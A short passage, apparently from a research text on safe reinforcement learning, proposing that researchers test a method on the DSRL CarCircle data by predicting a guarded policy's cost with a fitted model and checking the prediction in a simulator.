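Researchers could run that test on the method using DSRL. They could fit an equivalent of the patient model to the CarCircle log, train a policy with the guardian, and use the model to predict the policy's cost. They could then run the policy in the simulator to measure the prediction error.
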